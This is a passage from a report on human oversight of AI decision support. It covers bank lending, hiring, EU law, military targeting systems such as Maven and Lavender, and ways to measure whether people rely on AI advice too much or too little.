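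A framework called meaningful human control is meant to prevent such gaps. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, but the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the idea into two conditions that apply to AI systems generally. They use "system" to mean the software together with the people, rules and organisation around it.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Kozlovski's example is a self-driving car whose passenger wants to be home for a football match. The car's driving should reflect that wish, but also the passenger's wish to arrive alive and the traffic laws. At the bank, the fact that the garage is the only repair shop for miles has to be able to affect the decision, through either the software's score or the officer. If the score doesn't reflect it and she isn't free to act on it, the system fails to track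 that reason, even though she signs the form.

Tracing requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does. A company can't meet this condition just by designating someone as responsible. Kozlovski discusses the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car with a human test driver inside. To satisfy the condition, the driver would have needed suitable training and a car that made it possible to intervene in time. Herbert fails the condition because he misunderstands what his software does.

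Kozlovski finds that none of the three proposals for tracking deals with choices that the reasons leave open. One would have systems respond only to good reasons, but a car built that way might refuse to drive a gambler to a casino. Another would set moral boundaries in advance and let the passenger choose such destinations. A third would rank reasons, so that a car lets its owner drive until she fails to slow down for an obstacle, and then puts safety first. None of these settles whether the bank should give jobs more weight than local services. Tracking can't require the software to find a single right answer where there isn't one, but it can reasonably require the software not to hide that the choice is open.

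### Why access to the reasons isn't enough

Adding explanations to the software would only partly help Herbert answer for the decision. Suppose an unbiased version showed that it ranked Abigail higher because she has six years of experience with clients, while April has only two years of experience and better technical training. Herbert could repeat this to April, but if she asked why experience counts for more than training, he could only say that the software weights it that way.

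Kozlovski draws on the philosopher Zeiser, who holds that a decision is attributable to a person only if its value judgements reflect their own. Herbert never judged that experience matters more, so the decision isn't fully his, even if every fact in the explanation is correct. Kozlovski therefore wants explanations to include the value judgements the system arrived at and those its designers built in.

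Even that may not be enough. If Herbert can see the weight on experience but can't change it, he knows whose judgement he is applying, though it still isn't his own. He could make it his own by considering the alternatives and deciding he agrees, provided he is free to act differently if he disagrees.

Employees often apply other people's value judgements without leaving a responsibility gap. A tax official doesn't choose the tax rates, but the legislature answers for them. Likewise, if the company's board has discussed and adopted the weight the software gives to experience, the board can answer for that weight while Herbert answers for how he assessed the two women. The gap remains when an engineer set the weight during testing, or the software learned it from old decisions, and nobody with authority adopted it.

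### Is a good justification enough?

Some philosophers argue that justifying a decision matters more than seeing inside the algorithm. Whether a loan is good depends on facts about the business, and software often relies on stand-ins for those facts. If the officer learns that the garage's postcode lowered its score, she still doesn't know whether the garage will repay. A justification that mentions its expiring lease would help her much more, even if the software never used the lease, and might alert her to something she had overlooked. When people decide without software, we ask whether their stated reasons are good and whether they apply them consistently, rather than trying to read their minds.

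Judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, even when they know the facts. Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that if judges respond rationally to that uncertainty, their written opinions will often explain their decisions incompletely and won't match how they actually decided. So we can't reject software merely because its stated reasons differ from its internal workings, since a conscientious judge's stated reasons may also differ from how they decided.

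This reply is right that April needs a reason that would withstand criticism more than she needs a diagram of the software. But decisions that are each well justified can still be unfair when taken together. Suppose the bank's software rejects some businesses if they have less than three years of accounts and others only if they have less than two. Either rule is reasonable, so each rejection letter looks fine. If the software applies the stricter rule mostly to immigrant owners, only someone who compares many letters will notice. The bank can make that comparison without examining the algorithm, so the reply still holds, provided someone at the bank does this.

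Software can also justify correct decisions badly. Barot describes a study by Jin and colleagues of a model that diagnosed clinical cases from medical images. Its diagnoses were highly accurate, sometimes more so than doctors', but it often misinterpreted the images and gave flawed reasoning for a correct diagnosis. A doctor who noticed the flawed reasoning might reject the correct diagnosis.

The reply fails when the choice is open. The officer could justify funding either the bakery or the garage, so neither justification explains why one was funded instead of the other, as with the banana and the pear. Someone has to be able to say what settled the choice, whether that was the ratio between jobs and local services, a lottery or the officer's own commitment. If the software settled it, the part that did so needs to be visible, but the rest can stay closed.

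### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's general data-protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Barot lists three exceptions: the person has consented, a contract makes the processing necessary, or a law explicitly provides for it.

The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores showed that a decision signed by a person still falls under this rule if that person always relies on the score. A company that only sells scores may therefore be legally making decisions. In some systems, an algorithm chooses which cases a person sees and which ones the software decides alone. Barot thinks these systems don't meet the requirements of European law unless people intervene at several levels, because the choice of cases is itself automated.

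Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring and lending. In Barot's summary, a person must be able to detect errors, depart from the system's output and interrupt the system. Under the law, the people in charge should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust the output too much. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output and still did worse when the output contained errors.

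These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Article 22 of the GDPR applies now, so a bank can't wait until December 2027 to check whether its officers ever disagree with their software.

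The bank needs evidence that its officers considered each case and could have decided differently. Requiring them to reject a certain share of recommendations would not provide that evidence, and it would produce bad loans if the software is usually right.

### Rules for overriding a recommendation

The loan officer should have the authority to fund the garage without a countersignature that she wouldn't need for the bakery. The bank can require two signatures on loans above a certain sum, whichever business the software recommends. She should also be able to change the weights within the range the bank has approved, or reject a recommendation because of a fact the software has no field for.

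She needs time to use that authority. Barot reports that people who have very little time to decide follow the algorithm's suggestions closely. A target of 40 files in an eight-hour day leaves 12 minutes for each. If it takes 15 minutes to read a set of accounts, the officer can't disagree on good grounds, even though she has the right to override the recommendation.

The bank shouldn't penalise a loan officer for a reasoned disagreement that turns out badly. Suppose one in ten sound loans defaults. An officer who approves 20 sound loans against the software's recommendation can expect two defaults, even though every override was right. If her manager investigates only those two, she will soon learn to accept whatever the software recommends. The manager should review a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations in the same way, and judge each decision by what the officer could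 have known when she made it. Barot warns that people with more discretion also carry more of the responsibility, so the bank should say in advance that it will support a reasoned override.

Many organisations ask for a reason only when someone rejects the advice. This adds a fixed penalty to every disagreement, like the judge's extra 0.1. If the judge has to give a reason whatever she decides, with the same paperwork either way, she compares p + 0.1 with 0.4 + 0.1, and her threshold returns to 0.4. The fear of blame remains.

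The written reason for a decision can be short, but it should include a fact about the case and, if the facts left the choice open, the value judgement that settled it. "Agree with the recommendation" isn't enough. A loan officer could write, "Both applicants can repay, and I put local services first because this is the only repair shop for miles," which would let the officer answer for the decision a year later. People who write reasons all day will start copying and pasting them, so in high-volume work the software could ask for a reason in a random tenth of cases. The chance of being asked must be the same whether the person accepts or rejects the advice.

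These rules will also protect bad overrides, and the bail study suggests there may be many. The bank should therefore tell officers how their overrides turned out. If overrides of the repayment forecast keep doing worse than the forecast, the bank can offer training or stop officers from overriding it. But if the forecast alone then determines who gets a loan, the bank has to treat those cases as automated decisions under Article 22. A poor record at predicting repayment doesn't justify taking away the officer's choice between two businesses that are equally likely to repay.

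Finally, the organisation should decide who will answer for each part of a decision. Barot concludes that the organisation using a system and its designer must share responsibility. At Herbert's company, the supplier could answer for how well the software predicts performance, the board for the weight given to experience, and Herbert for his reading of the applications. One of them also has to write to April. Before the company starts using the software, it should check that this person can get the information for the letter, since it may be impossible to reconstruct what the software weighed after a complaint has been made.

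## A case under pressure: military targets and courses of action

Armed forces use decision-support systems to find targets, rank them and suggest ways to attack them. Commanders may have only minutes to approve a strike and can't reverse it, so they often lack the time and written reasons that help a loan officer.

### From sensor data to approval

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on American military AI, describes an imaginary strike from start to finish. Analysts ask decision support software to find targets in an area. The software combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual military movements. It gives the analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians.

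At this stage, it is easy to lose track of how uncertain the detections are. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through the area in a week and 50 of them belong to the enemy. Software that flags 90% of the enemy's vehicles and only 1% of the others will flag 45 enemy vehicles and about 100 civilian ones, so more than two thirds of its detections will be wrong. Other sources can correct many of these mistakes, but only if they add new information. If the villagers' posts are about the same lorry the satellite saw, they confirm that there is a lorry but not that it carries soldiers, and a single confidence figure hides that difference.

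Ranking can hide options too. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that software may learn to rank low-value targets that are easy to confirm above more important ones that are harder to confirm. An analyst who works down the list may never reach the more important targets.

A target list can also make people skip a legal question. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to verify that a target is a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a human must make that decision. If a building reaches an analyst already labelled "target 14", she may start by asking how to attack it and assume that somebody else has checked whether attacking it is lawful.

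In the memo's example, an analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the software matches available aircraft and other weapons platforms with munitions. Then the target prepares to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in position, and the available munition has a larger blast radius. The software flags this and updates its estimate of civilian harm. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target will escape against the greater risk to civilians.

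This system is better than many because it shows the downsides of changing the plan. But the analyst asked for ways to strike, so the list leaves out holding fire and following the target until it leaves the village, unless somebody adds them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design with the same weakness. It would compare whole plans by criteria such as probability of success, estimated damage rates and reliability, and recommend the "optimal" one. Its explanations of where each plan gains or loses would help a commander adjust a plan but wouldn't reveal that a plan was missing.

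### A moving target and a mutiny

Suppose the commander is certain to hit the target if she strikes now, and expects four civilian deaths. If she waits twenty minutes for an aircraft with a smaller bomb, she expects one civilian death, but there is a 30% chance that the target will escape first. She can also let it go. If destroying the target is worth V civilian lives, her options have these values:

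Strike now = V − 4

Wait = 0.7(V − 1) = 0.7V − 0.7

Don't strike = 0

Not striking is best if V is below 1, waiting if it is between 1 and 11, and striking now if it is above 11. Software can estimate the deaths and the chance of escape, but no data can determine V. A program that ranks these options by adding up benefits and harms still uses some value of V, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

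The law doesn't set the number either. It forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls this a qualitative judgement that depends on context. The law may well rule out striking now, since commanders must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. But two conscientious commanders could still disagree about whether to wait or let the target go.

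There is even less to calculate in Kozlovski's example of a mutiny over unpaid wages. Officers have sometimes negotiated with such mutineers and sometimes punished them harshly, even with executions. The officer in charge has to consider what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski argues that more diligence, information or computing power wouldn't reveal a best response, because several responses are valid.

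He is probably right about the final choice, but software could still help before it by working out how much the army owes the soldiers, whether it can pay them by Friday, and what happened after earlier mutinies. Those facts would make some responses indefensible, such as executing men whom the army could pay tomorrow. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) proposes an "option-generator" model, in which AI helps but people keep the decision. That suits a mutiny better than a recommendation does. The officer should still write down his own options first.

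### What is known about Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon experiment to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that it now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, and that a Pentagon official has demonstrated how it turns a threat into a set of options for a commander. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to military leaders that Maven would become an official programme, which gives it stable long-term funding. tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian report relaying Reuters, adds that the US had already used Maven in thousands of strikes on Iran.

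The US military says that it used AI in the Iran campaign to identify potential targets and speed up decisions, and that commanders always make the final call. Palantir, Maven's main contractor, says its software doesn't make decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. Newsmax reports that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on how well Maven had performed in Iran.

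Journalists describe a process that leaves people little time to check targets. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. To spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets, the military would need about 104 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. It may have that many people, and it attacks far fewer targets than it processes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the pace of attacks in Iran at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

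Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. This is one man's experience, and none of these accounts compares officers' decisions with and without AI. The closest measurements come from other fields. For example, many of the pilots in the engine-fire simulation followed bad advice, as did many of the online volunteers who treated aliens under time pressure. Officers learn to expect deception, so they may be more careful than the volunteers. But the pilots were professionals too, so until an army has tested its officers, it should assume they have the same weakness.

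### Three disputed cases

The Airwars investigation *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi, drawing on a book by Manson, reports that Maven detected a vehicle US personnel had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

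On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The important question was who was inside it, which detecting a vehicle doesn't establish. The commander may also have had reasons that aren't public.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the system reduced it. That doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, which could have increased civilian deaths with or without AI. The number of strikes Maven has aided is classified, so outsiders can't separate the two explanations.

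Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of the February 2024 air strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Central Command later said it "did not know" what part AI had played in the strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If the military keeps no record of which strikes AI contributed to, it can't learn whether AI makes its strikes more or less accurate.

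### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known allegations concern Lavender, an Israeli system. Human Rights Watch relies on an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that the Israeli military used Lavender to nominate tens of thousands of people as suspected members of Palestinian armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each nomination before a strike. Many reportedly checked only that the target was male, although they knew that some identifications were wrong. One officer reportedly described himself as a rubber stamp. The Israeli military disputed this account in 2024. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

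If the report is accurate, the officers' check that a target was male would have caught few of the system's mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are wrong, and nine of those ten are men mistaken for fighters. The check catches one mistake and approves the other nine. Spending more than 20 seconds on it wouldn't help. The officer would need to check something else, such as who is using the phone that led to the nomination.

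In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine reported Israeli practice and argue that such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets. They conclude that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that the law leaves to people.

### Could AI reduce civilian deaths?

The ICRC accepts that decision support may reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use it well. Software could track where civilians are, recognise the emblems that mark protected people and buildings, or help choose the weapon that would do least harm around a target. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties. These benefits are plausible because a tired officer can easily overlook a school behind a warehouse.

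But the ICRC also warns that war is a bad environment for machine learning. Enemies deceive sensors and change their tactics, so the data behind a system can go out of date soon after the fighting starts. When several systems feed into one decision, an error in one can spread through the rest. Someone under pressure may then launch an attack based on the output alone and become a "human rubber stamp".

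Human Rights Watch agrees with much of this but goes further, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states can guarantee reliable systems, lawful data and human control at a speed people can manage. It argues that armies are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them, and are therefore testing them on real people.

Even a system that makes each strike safer for civilians can increase total civilian deaths. Suppose an army carries out 50 strikes a day, each killing 0.4 civilians on average, so 20 civilians die each day. New software halves the deaths per strike to 0.2 but allows 300 strikes a day, so 60 civilians die each day. Total deaths over the war will then be higher unless the faster strikes end it in a third of the time or less.

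Armies may also say they have no time for more checks. Human Rights Watch answers that an army that chooses a faster method can't use the resulting time pressure as an excuse to skip precautions. This argument is convincing for strikes the army plans itself, but less so when the enemy sets the pace, as when a missile launcher is about to fire.

The ICRC's conditional approach makes more sense for software that only warns of civilians than for software that nominates people to attack. A mistaken warning may delay a lawful strike or let a target escape, but a mistaken nomination can get a family killed. Commanders using warning software would still have to remember that civilians may be present when it gives no warning. The case for a moratorium is much stronger for software that nominates people, because the armies that claim it works haven't published the evidence.

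### Why rules for autonomous weapons miss decision support

The main American policy on lethal autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute the lack of scrutiny of such software to a presumption that it preserves human judgement because a person still authorises the use of force.

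Two systems could use the same model and select the same building, but one launches a missile by itself while the other waits for an officer, who presses "accept" after 20 seconds. Rules about autonomous weapons cover the first system but can miss the second, even though the officer may have contributed only the click. The European court avoided this mistake in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

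A company's terms of use can leave the same gap. Newsmax reports that Anthropic, whose model Claude lets people query Maven in ordinary language, demanded that the Pentagon not use Claude for fully automated strikes. The Pentagon resented this demand, which would still allow an officer to approve every target the system suggested.

Humanitarian law still applies to people who use decision support, and the ICRC argues that states must include decision support in their legal reviews of new weapons when it is part of how a weapon is used. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also extend the directive. They want one named person to be accountable for each engagement, and operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. Naming someone is useful only if that person has time for the review, because otherwise they will take the blame for a pace their superiors chose.

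Governments have begun to discuss decision support at the United Nations, which convened informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 under General Assembly resolution 80/58. In its briefing for the exchanges, Human Rights Watch focused on decisions to use force and left out autonomous weapons, for which it seeks a separate treaty. It asked states to disclose how their armed forces use AI, to develop common practices for testing and legal review, and to discuss which uses to prohibit. It also complained that earlier declarations use the vague term "responsibility" instead of stating what existing law requires. Such exchanges can set an agenda for later talks but aren't binding. In September, critics at a hearing in Washington were still warning that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than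 humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### What a commander can use in ten minutes

Many of the proposed safeguards take more time than the decision allows. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to preserve a readable record of the AI's reasoning, but nobody will have time to read several pages of it while a target is driving away. The record may help investigators later, although Kozlovski's warning about plausible but inaccurate explanations applies to it too.

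The ICRC wants users to check the output against all other intelligence reasonably available, which is fair when a strike takes days to plan. If the commander has ten minutes, she should make the one check most likely to expose a fatal mistake, with a source the software hasn't already used. For the lorry, she could ask a nearby unit whether anyone has seen who is inside.

The screen can help her with information she can read in a few seconds. It should always list "keep watching" and "don't strike" beside the strike options, with the likely consequences of each. It should also show what remains unconfirmed, for example "Image 40 minutes old, occupants unconfirmed", and name the person who decided that the target was a military objective.

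The ICRC also recommends tactical patience, which means slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. The commander could decide before an operation that, unless the target is about to attack, she won't strike until someone has made the check, even if time runs out. Some lawful targets will escape under this rule, and a few of them may kill people later. Her superiors have to accept that in advance, or she will fear letting a target go just as a judge fears releasing a defendant.

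A limit on the number of targets would probably do more than any of these measures, because it doesn't depend on one person's self-discipline under pressure. If a proper check takes ten minutes, an officer can check at most 48 targets in an eight-hour shift. If headquarters sends her 400, she will have to approve or reject most of them without a proper check. Headquarters should set the limit by how many targets people can check, rather than by how many the software can find.

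After each strike, the unit should record what the AI contributed, even if nobody has complained. The ICRC wants armed forces to review how the system performed and how people responded to it, and to suspend it if they find a serious problem. An army can suspend the system only if its officers can still plan a strike without it.

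## Testing whether the human still decides well

An army whose officers can no longer plan a strike without their software may not find out until the software fails. It could find out earlier by testing the officers without the software, and a bank or hospital could do the same with its staff. The easiest judgements to test are those with a known right answer, such as whether a past borrower repaid.

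### Person alone, system alone, and both

Suppose the bank picks 100 old loan applications whose outcomes it knows. For each one, a loan officer predicts whether the borrower repaid, sees the repayment model's prediction, and then gives a final answer. She gets 80 right on her own, the model gets 85 right, and 83 of her final answers are right.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies compare only how well people do with AI and without it. By that comparison the model helps, because the bank gets 83 right answers with it and 80 without it. But the bank would have had 85 right answers if it had used the model's predictions alone.

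The officer rejected 5 of the model's 85 correct predictions and corrected 3 of its 15 wrong ones, so she got 83 right, 2 fewer than the model alone. A person makes a system more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, and a very accurate system leaves her few to correct.

The 5 rejections suggest that she needs a better reason to believe the model when it is right, such as its record with similar businesses. The 12 acceptances suggest that she needs to see the evidence against a prediction or have more time to check it. A bank that knows only her total can't tell which problem to work on.

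Her first answers make the diagnosis more precise. Suppose they compare with the model's predictions like this:

| Before she saw the prediction | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 70 |
| Only the model right | 15 | 10 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 |

In 5 of the 12 cases where she accepted a wrong prediction, she had already made the same mistake, so hiding the prediction wouldn't have helped. In the other 7, she gave up a right answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so only 25 of the 100 cases here are informative. She switched to the model's right answer in 10 of the 15 where she was initially wrong, and kept her own right answer in 3 of the 10 where the model was wrong.

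The table also shows her maximum possible score. She would have scored 95 if she had always picked the right answer when either she or the model had it. If she had been right only where the model was also right, the maximum would have been 85, and no screen could have raised it without giving her new information.

This procedure tests only designs in which people answer before seeing the prediction. To test a screen that shows the prediction immediately, the bank needs to compare officers who see it from the start with officers who never see it. The bank should also count wrongly predicted defaults and wrongly predicted repayments separately, because officers can change how much evidence they need to predict a default without changing their total score.

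A two-point gap is weak evidence in a test this small. It comes from eight cases, five spoiled and three corrected, which could easily have split the other way by chance. If the same pattern continued, the bank would need about 800 applications for the gap to reach two standard errors.

Researchers haven't agreed on a standard measure either. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They found three competing views of what this "appropriate reliance" means. Twenty of the studies tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Trust questionnaires don't solve the problem, because people can trust a system that misleads them or distrust one they have to use anyway.

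### Wrong answers that were reasonable

Judging people by their error count can be unfair. Suppose the model is right about 95% of established shops, and an officer accepts its predictions when nothing in a shop's file looks odd. She will be wrong one time in twenty, and an auditor who knows the outcome will call that over-reliance. But she could not have known which shops would default, and rejecting all the predictions would have been much worse.

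Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, add that the usual definition leads to contradictions. The officer made 83 correct decisions to the model's 85, which suggests that she should have followed the model more, but 12 of her 17 errors came from following it.

They propose comparing her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This ideal person sees the file and both answers, knows how often each side is right about files like this one, and picks the answer more likely to be right. The reliance level, γ, is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

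γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

The officer followed the model in 17 of 25 disagreements, so her γ is 68%. To judge whether that was too high, suppose 13 of the disagreements concerned established businesses, and the model was right about 12 of them. Suppose the other 12 concerned young businesses, and she was right about 9, and that nothing else in the files helps to tell who is right.

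The ideal decision-maker would use the model's answer for established businesses and the officer's own answer for young ones. That gives 21 right answers where the two disagree and 91 overall.

| Way of deciding | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 85 |
| Ideal choice in every case | 91 |
| Ideal choice, but following the model 17 times | 89 |
| The officer | 83 |

The ideal γ is 13 out of 25, or 52%, so she did over-rely on the model. But she lost only 2 right answers that way (91 − 89). She lost the other 6 by following the model in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the most right answers she could gain by choosing case by case instead of always using the better of the two, her or the model. That is 91 − 85 = 6 here, so the losses are 0.33 and 1. Telling her to trust the model less would address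 only the reliance loss. She mainly needs to know that the model is weak on young businesses.

Even the ideal decision-maker, who does as well as anyone could with those files, gets four of the disagreements wrong. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would record these errors as one case of over-reliance and three of under-reliance.

It is hard to decide what she could have known. If an analyst sorts the 25 disagreements by trade, street and the owner's age, each group will contain one file, and the ideal decision-maker will appear to get every case right. The analyst should therefore choose the groups before seeing the outcomes. The method also allows only two answers in each case, so a doctor who doubts both the suggested diagnosis and her own, and thinks of a third, can outperform the "ideal" choice.

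### What the pooled experiments add

The best evidence across many tasks also comes from three-way comparisons between the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 such comparisons, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the human and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

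One set of experiments in their review used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews made the AI's results worse, while people who were good at identifying birds improved on them. The bird experts may have been better at rejecting bad advice, or they may simply have made different mistakes from the AI's, which would have raised the best accuracy the two could reach together.

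The type of task also mattered. Combinations fell short by 0.27 when people chose among fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations were 0.19 ahead, though that gain wasn't statistically significant. About 85% of the effects concerned choices among fixed options, the kind of task decision support usually serves.

The 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. It reports a shortfall of 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This differs from the earlier figure by only about one standard error, so there is no good evidence that combinations have got worse, but the shortfall persists with newer AI.

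Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 data, but in the update's newer studies, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This could be merely because explanations lead people to accept more advice from a system that performs better than they do. Human-AI combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Both findings are exploratory and don't establish cause. AI agents did the update's searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

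In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes the shortfall of human-AI combinations mostly to people rejecting good advice. It says they do this because they want to contribute, underestimate the system, and trust human judgement more. That may be right for very accurate systems, which rarely give people a wrong answer to accept. But Guo and colleagues cite several experiments in which most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice. An organisation can't assume that its staff fit either account, so it has to count both kinds of error.

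### Judges with and without a risk score

A test on old files can't show what people do when somebody's freedom depends on the decision. Accurate predictions may also change nothing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large randomised pilot in which caseworkers given a tool that suggested employment programmes for jobseekers largely ignored it. Liu and colleagues therefore want organisations to test how a system affects decisions and outcomes, as well as how well it predicts.

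Researchers ran such a test with judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. The county's version also recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes how, over 30 months from 2017 to 2019, an independent court official calculated the score for every case but showed it to the judge only in the even-numbered ones.

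Nobody can observe whether a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Randomisation gets around it because the groups judged with and without the score should contain about the same share of people who would behave if released. Suppose that judges without the score release 75 of 100 defendants, of whom 60 behave and 15 offend. Judges with the score release 80 of 100, of whom 64 behave and 16 offend. The score has led to one more mistaken release and four fewer needless demands for bail. We can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of needless demands in either group.

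*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. Showing judges the score did not significantly change how often they made mistakes. Following the score's recommendations alone would have led to more needless demands for bail than the judges' decisions did. The best rule the researchers found for when to show the score would have reduced mistakes about new crimes by only about one percentage point.

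These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The design may also understate the effect, because a judge who sees the score in half her cases can learn what it usually recommends and apply that in the other half, which would make the two groups look more alike.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a larger experiment in Utah, with 9,855 cases. The judges there worked from files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the recommendations. They demanded cash bail where the system recommended release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% of all cases with it. In both Utah and Dane County, the score brought judges about six percentage points closer to its recommendations, but it made the Utah judges more lenient and the Dane County judges slightly harsher. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions,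 also finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That is compatible with the larger effect in Kentucky's marginal cases.

Whether those six points made the Utah decisions better depends on how one weighs the harms involved. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether cash bail would prevent it. Bail is pointless for someone who would behave anyway and for someone who will offend either way, and it can make some people more likely to offend. Imai and colleagues calculated the results for many weightings of the harms of bail, crime and regret over demanding bail needlessly. In general, the more harm they assigned to bail, the better the decisions with the score looked. For some weightings, they couldn't tell from the data which decisions were better.

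### A swap test for open choices

The bank can't use an accuracy test to evaluate the officer's choice between the bakery and the garage, because both loans are defensible. But it can measure how much a recommendation affects her choice. The swap test described here is this report's proposal, not an established method.

The bank collects pairs of applications that remain open over its whole range of approved weights. For each pair, it randomly divides the officers into two groups. One group sees a recommendation mark on option A, and the other sees it on option B. Everything else on the screen stays the same. Then:

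effect of the mark = share choosing A with the mark on A − share choosing A with the mark on B

If 80% of officers choose the marked option whether it is A or B, then 80% choose A when A is marked and 20% choose A when B is marked, so the mark moves the choice by 60 percentage points. Provided nobody deliberately picks against the mark, 20 officers in 100 would choose A regardless, 20 would choose B regardless, and 60 would choose whichever option the bank marked. The 80% acceptance rate alone doesn't measure this influence, because about 50% would "accept" a random mark that had no influence.

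With 100 choices in each group, chance could move the result by roughly 11 to 14 points, so the bank could be sure that an effect of 60 points was real, but not one of 10.

A large effect doesn't mean that the officers chose badly, since taking the marked loan is a reasonable way to save time when both are defensible. But whoever controls the mark then controls most of the open choices. Suppose the bank faces 200 such choices a year, each between a business that creates more jobs and one that does more for local services. The first kind gets 160 of the loans if the software always marks it, and 40 if the software always marks the second. The setting therefore determines who gets 120 of the loans, although an officer signed for each one.

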